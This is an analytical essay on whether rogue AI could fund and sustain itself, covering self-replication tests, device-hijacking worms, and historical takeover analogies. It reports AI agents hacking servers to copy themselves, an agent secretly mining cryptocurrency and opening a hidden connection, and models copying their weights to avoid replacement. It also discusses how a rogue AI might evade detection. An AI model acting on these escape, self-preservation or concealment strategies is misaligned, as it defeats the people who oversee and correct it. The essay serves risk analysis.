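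In AISI's results for the third quarter of 2025, the five top models did best at obtaining compute and money. They did worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines, so a shortage of money was not the main obstacle in these tests. AISI ran the tests in simplified environments, where getting money is presumably much easier than it would be with a bank's fraud department watching. That may explain why the models did well at it despite their trouble with identity checks. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would try.

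In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published a test of the whole process. Pan and colleagues had already got a model to copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but it had access to the target machine from the start. Palisade's agents had to break in first. Each agent received a single prompt telling it to hack a server and install a complete copy of a model there, and the software it needed to act as an agent. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

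| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
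| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues leave out runs in which a model refused to take part. The last column counts these as failures, which more than halves the rates for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. The higher figures are probably the better guide to rogue AI, because a system already trying to spread would not refuse. Unlike the Qwen models, the Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 per cent therefore measures how well it could spread another company's model.

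The team also ran a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt and left it alone. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which attacked the third, and so on. After 2 hours and 41 minutes the chain had reached the fourth machine, and the researchers stopped it.

The test was much easier than spreading across the real internet would be. Every target had one simple security flaw and no additional defences, and the researchers made sure each machine in the chain had a processor powerful enough to run the model. The agents did not have to search for such machines or hide from their administrators.

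Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting alone. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, said the file the agent copied was about 119 gigabytes. Moving that much data across a company's network would probably attract attention. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, another expert, O'Reilly, said malware had copied itself between machines for decades but, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with a language model in the wild.

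### Hijacking cheap devices

Palisade's agents did not pay for anything. A rogue AI that could take over enough machines would have little need for an income, but it would then depend on the machines' owners not noticing it or not bothering to remove it.

Powerful processors are scarce and their owners guard them, but smaller models can run on much weaker hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across internet-connected household devices. They expect such a population to take days to double, which they call slow. If it doubled every three days without interference, one infected device would become about a million in two months, and nobody could shut them all down from a central point.

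In their experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. Many models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry out the steps in sequence.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that, of the tested models that anyone can download, only GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, could complete the sequence without help across a test network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. None of the tested models could both fit on the devices and complete the sequence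 without help.

The devices were also very slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, since a token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. METR had let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens on a task and found little benefit beyond 5 million. The boxes would need 148 days to write 5 million tokens. This somewhat overstates the time an agent would need, since agents read many of the tokens they use and reading is faster than writing. Even so, a rogue AI running on these boxes would be poorly suited to fraud in which victims expect quick replies.

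Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This would remove one of the two obstacles, though the boxes would be no faster. A replicator might also use household devices only as a first step towards breaking into data centres.

Outside experts reacted differently to the work. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because a worm that can improvise ways into unfamiliar devices might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the chance of AI models spreading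 by themselves was not zero, but nobody yet knew how high it was. At the end of October, Bonifacic argued in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that the threat was less novel than it seemed.

### Whether AI agents can earn money

The best-known case of an AI agent and illicit income involves ROME, a model that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected the training servers trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred across training runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity.

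According to the team, the agent diverted processors to mining and opened a hidden connection from one of the servers to an outside computer. Its instructions included neither action, and neither helped with the task. The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results.

This is good evidence that an agent can start a money-making activity that nobody requested, but much weaker evidence that an agent could live on the proceeds. The team did not say how much the mining earned or who would have received the money. The agent also spent nothing on compute, because it was using Alibaba's. The team and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, so the account still depends on the researchers' own reading of their logs.

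Cryptocurrency mining is also unlikely to pay for a rogue AI's rented compute. If a rented processor reliably earned more from mining than it cost to rent, its owner would make more by mining with it than by renting it out. Mining is therefore profitable mainly on stolen compute, which a rogue AI could use to run copies of itself instead. It might still mine to pay for things it could not steal.

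AI agents have been worse at ordinary business than one might expect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, cited running a profitable vending machine as something Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. She attributed this to agents still being worse than people at learning on the job and remembering things over long periods. Those weaknesses would also matter to a criminal business, which has to keep its stories consistent and move its money before anyone freezes it. But Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and only three months later its successor was five times as likely to succeed in Palisade's hacking test. Because that test did not involve trade, it is hard to tell how much the newer models have improved at running a business.

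Fraud could also be easier than shopkeeping because a fraudster can send thousands of messages and live on the few that work, while a shop that loses money on most of its sales will fail. A failed attempt would mostly use up a little of a rogue AI's compute, and carry a small risk of giving it away. The agents in these cases did not have to pay for their own compute out of their earnings, month after month, while other people tried to stop them. We would learn much more about METR's fraud estimate from a test with those conditions than from any number of separate tasks.

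### Rogue agents outside tests

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes AI systems that break into other people's computers or out of their own confinement from those that escape completely. He writes that break-ins and breakouts have both happened. His main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. He considers full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

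A rogue AI might also stay inside the company that made it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that agents would be able to make such a deployment substantially more robust within months.

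Such agents would need no income, because their developer would unknowingly be paying for their compute. But they would lose everything at once if somebody noticed. Selling stolen services or committing fraud might become attractive only after they left and had to replace that compute.

METR's access was unusually good, but it depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

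Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies on whether an agent would try to leave, as distinct from whether it could. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. In the other, by Meinke and colleagues, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers reward agents for appearing to solve a problem by any means available, so an agent might take extra compute simply to finish a difficult job. An agent with that motive has no obvious reason to set up a permanent criminal business, since it would need the extra compute only until the job was finished.

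### The people who keep AI running

Money is useful to a rogue AI only if somebody sells what it needs. Processors wear out, and people have to make new ones, install them in data centres and supply the electricity. A rogue AI with a billion dollars could not buy compute if these people stopped working.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair the power stations and the buildings that house its chips. To grow for long, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch these into chips and build new power sources. Today's systems clearly cannot do this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

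The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. In his debate with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, gave a median of 50 years, and allowed a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never arrive.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough, and that robots which need constant repair will never be cheap enough to replace people everywhere. He cites a company whose pavement robots deliver lunches. Six years ago they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but the company has grown much more slowly than he expected, even though the robots needed no great technical breakthrough.

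Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could recover much of it by trial and error. Lee is probably right that the physical work will take longer than the software. But his example of delivery robots may be a poor guide to chip factories, where demand is much greater and the customers are much richer.

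Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Neither has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain to get a real number.

This dependence does not rule out a rogue AI that lives on fraud, because those tens of millions of people would be serving ordinary customers, and the AI would only need to pass as a customer. Human criminals also rely on power stations and phone companies that they could never run themselves. But a rogue AI could survive only while the rest of the economy kept going, and it could not expand faster than people built processors.

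A rogue AI would also have to keep finding sellers of computing power who did not recognise it or did not care. A cloud company that identified such a customer could close its account and warn other companies. A small population of rogue AIs might avoid this by moving between suppliers, but one that rented thousands of processors would be harder to overlook. If it hijacked household devices, it would no longer need sellers, but it would still be using the owners' electricity and internet connections.

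Cotra thinks that full self-sufficiency is a late milestone and that weaker ones may matter more for policy. AI might soon be able to direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, so that it would no longer need human expertise. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might eventually be enough to keep an AI population running, while Lee thinks that mines, cables and repairs in so many places would require far more. If Cotra is right, a rogue AI could get by with a small number of coerced or willing helpers. A steady criminal income would make helpers easier to find, because the AI could pay them.

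## Where the comparison with rogue AI holds and fails

An AI system that could pay for its own compute would still be a small intruder in a very large human society. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small intruders sometimes win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

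Kokotajlo argues against the view that an AI would need something like magical technology to take over the world. The conquistadors had better ships, armour and cannons than their enemies, but they still lost soldiers in battle and often came close to defeat. He suggests that they also needed strategy and diplomacy to win. The conquistadors knew which local groups would join them and when they could get away with breaking a promise. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left.

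He wrote this as a blog post and warned that he was no historian. Readers objected that European diseases had contributed heavily to the conquests, so he added a caveat about times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. His answer to the objection is good for the Indian Ocean, where plague played no part, but weaker for Mexico, where smallpox had spread before the final assault.

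In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as mostly a matter of getting people to obey. A conqueror could start small, because each victory brought allies for the next battle and plunder to pay for reinforcements. He estimated that 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies.

### The missing home society

A rogue AI would have no home country that could send it help, as Cortés had in Spain. Kokotajlo writes that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", but concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a large state.

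His own figures suggest that home mattered more than he allows. Cortés landed with about 500 men and lost many when he fled the Aztec capital in 1520. He had about 1,000 Spaniards for the final assault, so at least half of them must have arrived after he did. Many had probably belonged to a Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that came to arrest him and joined him after he defeated it. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* goes further, treating Cortés as a man who attacked early and could have lost, and an eventual conquest as almost certain because of Europe's growing power.

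Katja Grace makes a more general version of the objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists what she sees as holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity. One is that people owe their power more to society than to individual intelligence, so a machine cleverer than any one person might still be weak by itself.

One possible answer is that a rogue AI would take much of society's knowledge and culture with it. Kokotajlo doubts that the conquistadors' equipment would have been enough without the experience they brought with them. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) argues that people are passing their culture on to AI systems, including law, markets and friendship, much as parents pass it on to children. The article presents this as a reason to welcome AI, but the argument also implies that a rogue AI would know far more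 about its surroundings than Cortés knew about Mexico.

Kokotajlo offers another answer, that an AI could use the society it was already in. He imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers rule through the humans who obey them.

However, knowledge and allies would not keep the machines running. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a processor lasts only about five to seven years, so an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. It could learn to make chips first, but people would notice it practising more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the existing workers to help, but they are spread across the world. One reader complained that the article overstated these difficulties because it never seriously tried to solve them from the AI's side. The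 argument is also weaker against an AI that left people alive, because it could go on using their power stations.

The remnant army is a better test of the home-society objection than the conquistadors are, because Taiwan did stop paying most of its troops. Writers on AI do not seem to have discussed this army, so no one has yet critiqued the comparison below.

| What a metropole supplies | The army's substitute after 1961 | What a rogue AI would need | Effect on the worry about rogue AI |
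|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Opium sales and tolls | Criminal income | Supports it |
| Weapons and equipment | Old American arms and Lao surplus | Processors and electricity | Weakens it, if sellers are careful |
| People | Local recruits | Copies of itself | Does not bear on it |
| Refuge and diplomatic cover | Thailand | Hosts that tolerate or overlook it | Supports it |
| Orders and purpose | The generals' own command | Stable goals | Hardly bears on it |

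### Income

Tuan's army kept nearly all its men after Taiwan's money stopped, even though it was based in a country that had banned opium, its main product. This is good evidence that a force can replace its pay with illegal income. But the army also had customers who wanted its opium, and Thai officials made money while it stayed in business. A rogue AI that lived on fraud would instead have victims, who have good reason to complain to their bank. One that sold stolen passwords or hacking services to criminals would be more like Tuan's army, because its customers would want it to survive.

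The AI would also have much higher running costs. The American subsidy of 1951–52 was at most about $7.50 a month for each soldier, or roughly $90 at today's prices. A copy of a model that needs two processors would cost nearly $3,000 a month, at $2 an hour for each processor. The soldiers cost so little partly because they took their food from the villages. A rogue AI could similarly cut its costs by breaking into other people's computers.

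The army also had time to build its business because money from Taiwan supported it through its first summer. A rogue AI on rented machines would need income almost at once to pay its first bill, unless it had escaped with stolen money.

### Processors and electricity

Soldiers can go without outside supplies for much longer than a rogue AI could. When Taiwan's deliveries stopped in 1953, the men kept their rifles, which could last fifteen years, and they could grow rice and vegetables and repair their huts. A processor wears out sooner and needs constant electricity, and the software on it stops as soon as someone switches it off.

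In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee similarly argues that a human body can work for ten to thirty years with the right inputs and can heal a cut finger, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. The Burmese army had to fight the remnant army man by man, whereas a data centre's owner could stop thousands of copies of an AI by cutting the power.

But a stopped copy of an AI can be started again, unlike the 70 Nationalists who died at Ban Khwan. The model's weights can sit on a disk for years without using electricity. A stored file cannot start itself, but if a person or another copy starts the model, it still has all the skills it had before. Anyone trying to get rid of a rogue AI would therefore have to find its stored files as well as the running copies.

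The army's trouble buying ammunition in 1950 is only partly reassuring about rogue AI. Thailand would not sell it any, but cloud companies rent processors to the public. A rogue AI could also use badly guarded processors, much as armed groups in the Shan hills used surplus Lao guns. The history is most reassuring if companies check their customers and monitor their machines.

### Copies in place of recruits

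Nothing in the army's history resembles an AI copying itself. Between the summer of 1950 and early 1953, the army's numbers doubled about every 13 months, mainly through refugees and forced recruits. New soldiers also needed training, whereas a new copy of a model has all the original's skills as soon as it starts running. A copy also does not age, so it does not need to be replaced, as the soldiers did, by sons who may prefer other work.

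Copies of an AI still need hardware to run on. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that an AI population could at first fit more copies on the same hardware by making its code more efficient or by training smaller models to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. It would eventually run out of such improvements and need more machines. The smaller models might also be worse at their work.

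If a rogue AI runs as identical copies, investigators who learn how one copy breaks into computers or hides its payments can look for the same signs everywhere. The army did not have this weakness, because a Lahu conscript, a Yunnanese trader and an officer from Taiwan shared no habit that would have given them all away.

The army's recruits resemble an AI's human helpers more than they resemble its copies. Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. The Shan hills are a discouraging precedent, because villagers there handed over opium to soldiers who threatened to kill their headmen. But the soldiers could come to the village in person, whereas an AI would have to blackmail people from a distance or pay someone to threaten them. Some people would run away or fight back, as some of the villagers did.

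### Hosts

Thailand's behaviour is probably the most worrying part of the history. It sheltered a foreign army in return for help against Communists, and then could not easily get rid of the army. A government at war might make a similar bargain with a rogue AI that attacked its enemy's computer networks. It might also deny any connection to the AI, as Thailand did with the army.

Thailand had no other troops who could do the job as well, but a government that wants AI for hacking would usually be better off running a model under its own control. It would have a strong reason to shelter a rogue AI only if that AI could do things the government's own models could not, or if the government wanted to be able to blame someone else.

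A rogue AI might not need anyone's consent, though, if it could pass as an ordinary customer. The Thai government could hardly have overlooked more than 3,000 soldiers with mules and mortars. But the AI would be less secure than Tuan was, because a provider could close its account much more easily than the Thai government could evict his army.

### Goals

Tuan's men spent much more of the 1960s buying and guarding opium than fighting Communists. Most of the likely causes, such as marriage, age and defeat, were human ones, so the army's history gives little reason to expect that a rogue AI living on crime would also settle into the business and lose interest in larger aims.

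A copied model doesn't necessarily change in these ways. A commenter called "random developer" points out that the weights of language models are normally frozen, and expensive to change even for someone who has them, so copies vary little. This is only a forum comment, but it correctly describes how companies usually run their models today.

A system with frozen weights may still behave differently over time. The commenter also suggests that models might get better at passing condensed information from one run to the next, and thinks something like this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If one copy spent months on fraud while another looked for processors, they could begin to act differently because they were working from different notes. How far they would diverge is unknown, and the soldiers' marriages provide no basis for an estimate.

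Copies of an AI could also quarrel, as Tuan and Li did despite having the same enemies. If each copy cared mainly about its own survival, they would have a reason to compete for processors. Kokotajlo, however, expects AI systems to coordinate well, and notes that the conquistadors won even while fighting one another. The split between Tuan and Li did not destroy their armies either, so division among rogue AIs would be a poor safeguard.

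### Surviving, growing and taking power

The remnant army survived for more than thirty years, but most of its growth came in the first three, while foreign governments were sending it weapons. Tuan and Li did not use their opium profits to build a much larger force after 1961. Khun Sa did build one with drug money, but he recruited in his own country, whereas Thailand would probably not have accepted 20,000 foreign soldiers in its hills.

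A rogue AI might face a similar limit, since a larger population would be easier to notice. It might be safest with a much smaller population than it could sustain.

The army came closest to taking power in 1952 and 1953, when it governed the land east of the Salween. It never threatened to take over the whole of Burma, and its invasions of Yunnan failed. Like the conquistadors, it was a small outside force with modern weapons in a region full of local conflicts. But in Yunnan it faced the PLA, which also had modern weapons and had far more men. Cortés had also gained local allies, while the army treated villagers so badly that it could only conscript them.

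This does not refute Kokotajlo, who never claimed that every small force wins. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. The remnant army falls between those parties and Cortés. It shows that a force can support itself without getting any closer to conquest.

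The Chilean military took a different route to power in 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses its coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, because the military seized control quickly and was hard to remove. The paper notes that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a capable AI could one day organise something similar from a distance. Chile's officers needed neither a distant home government nor an illegal income, because the state they overthrew had been paying and arming them. An AI system that companies and armies already relied on would be in a similar position, and might have a much better chance of taking power than one that had escaped and was supporting itself through fraud.

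Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly gain firm control of the world while still relying on humans for important physical work. Their dependence on human workers therefore protects people better against extinction than against losing control.

Trying to take power could also put an AI's survival at risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. If they could not, an AI would have to weigh its chance of winning against what it might lose by trying. Competition makes this choice harder. According to *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a group of AIs that waits may grow stronger, but a rival group may seize the best resources first. A group with human allies might decide to move sooner.

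Tuan and Li mostly chose safety. They never challenged the Thai government for control of the country, and the government let them stay. A rogue AI that also kept quiet and supported itself might be content with that, or it might be waiting until it was strong enough to win. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which.
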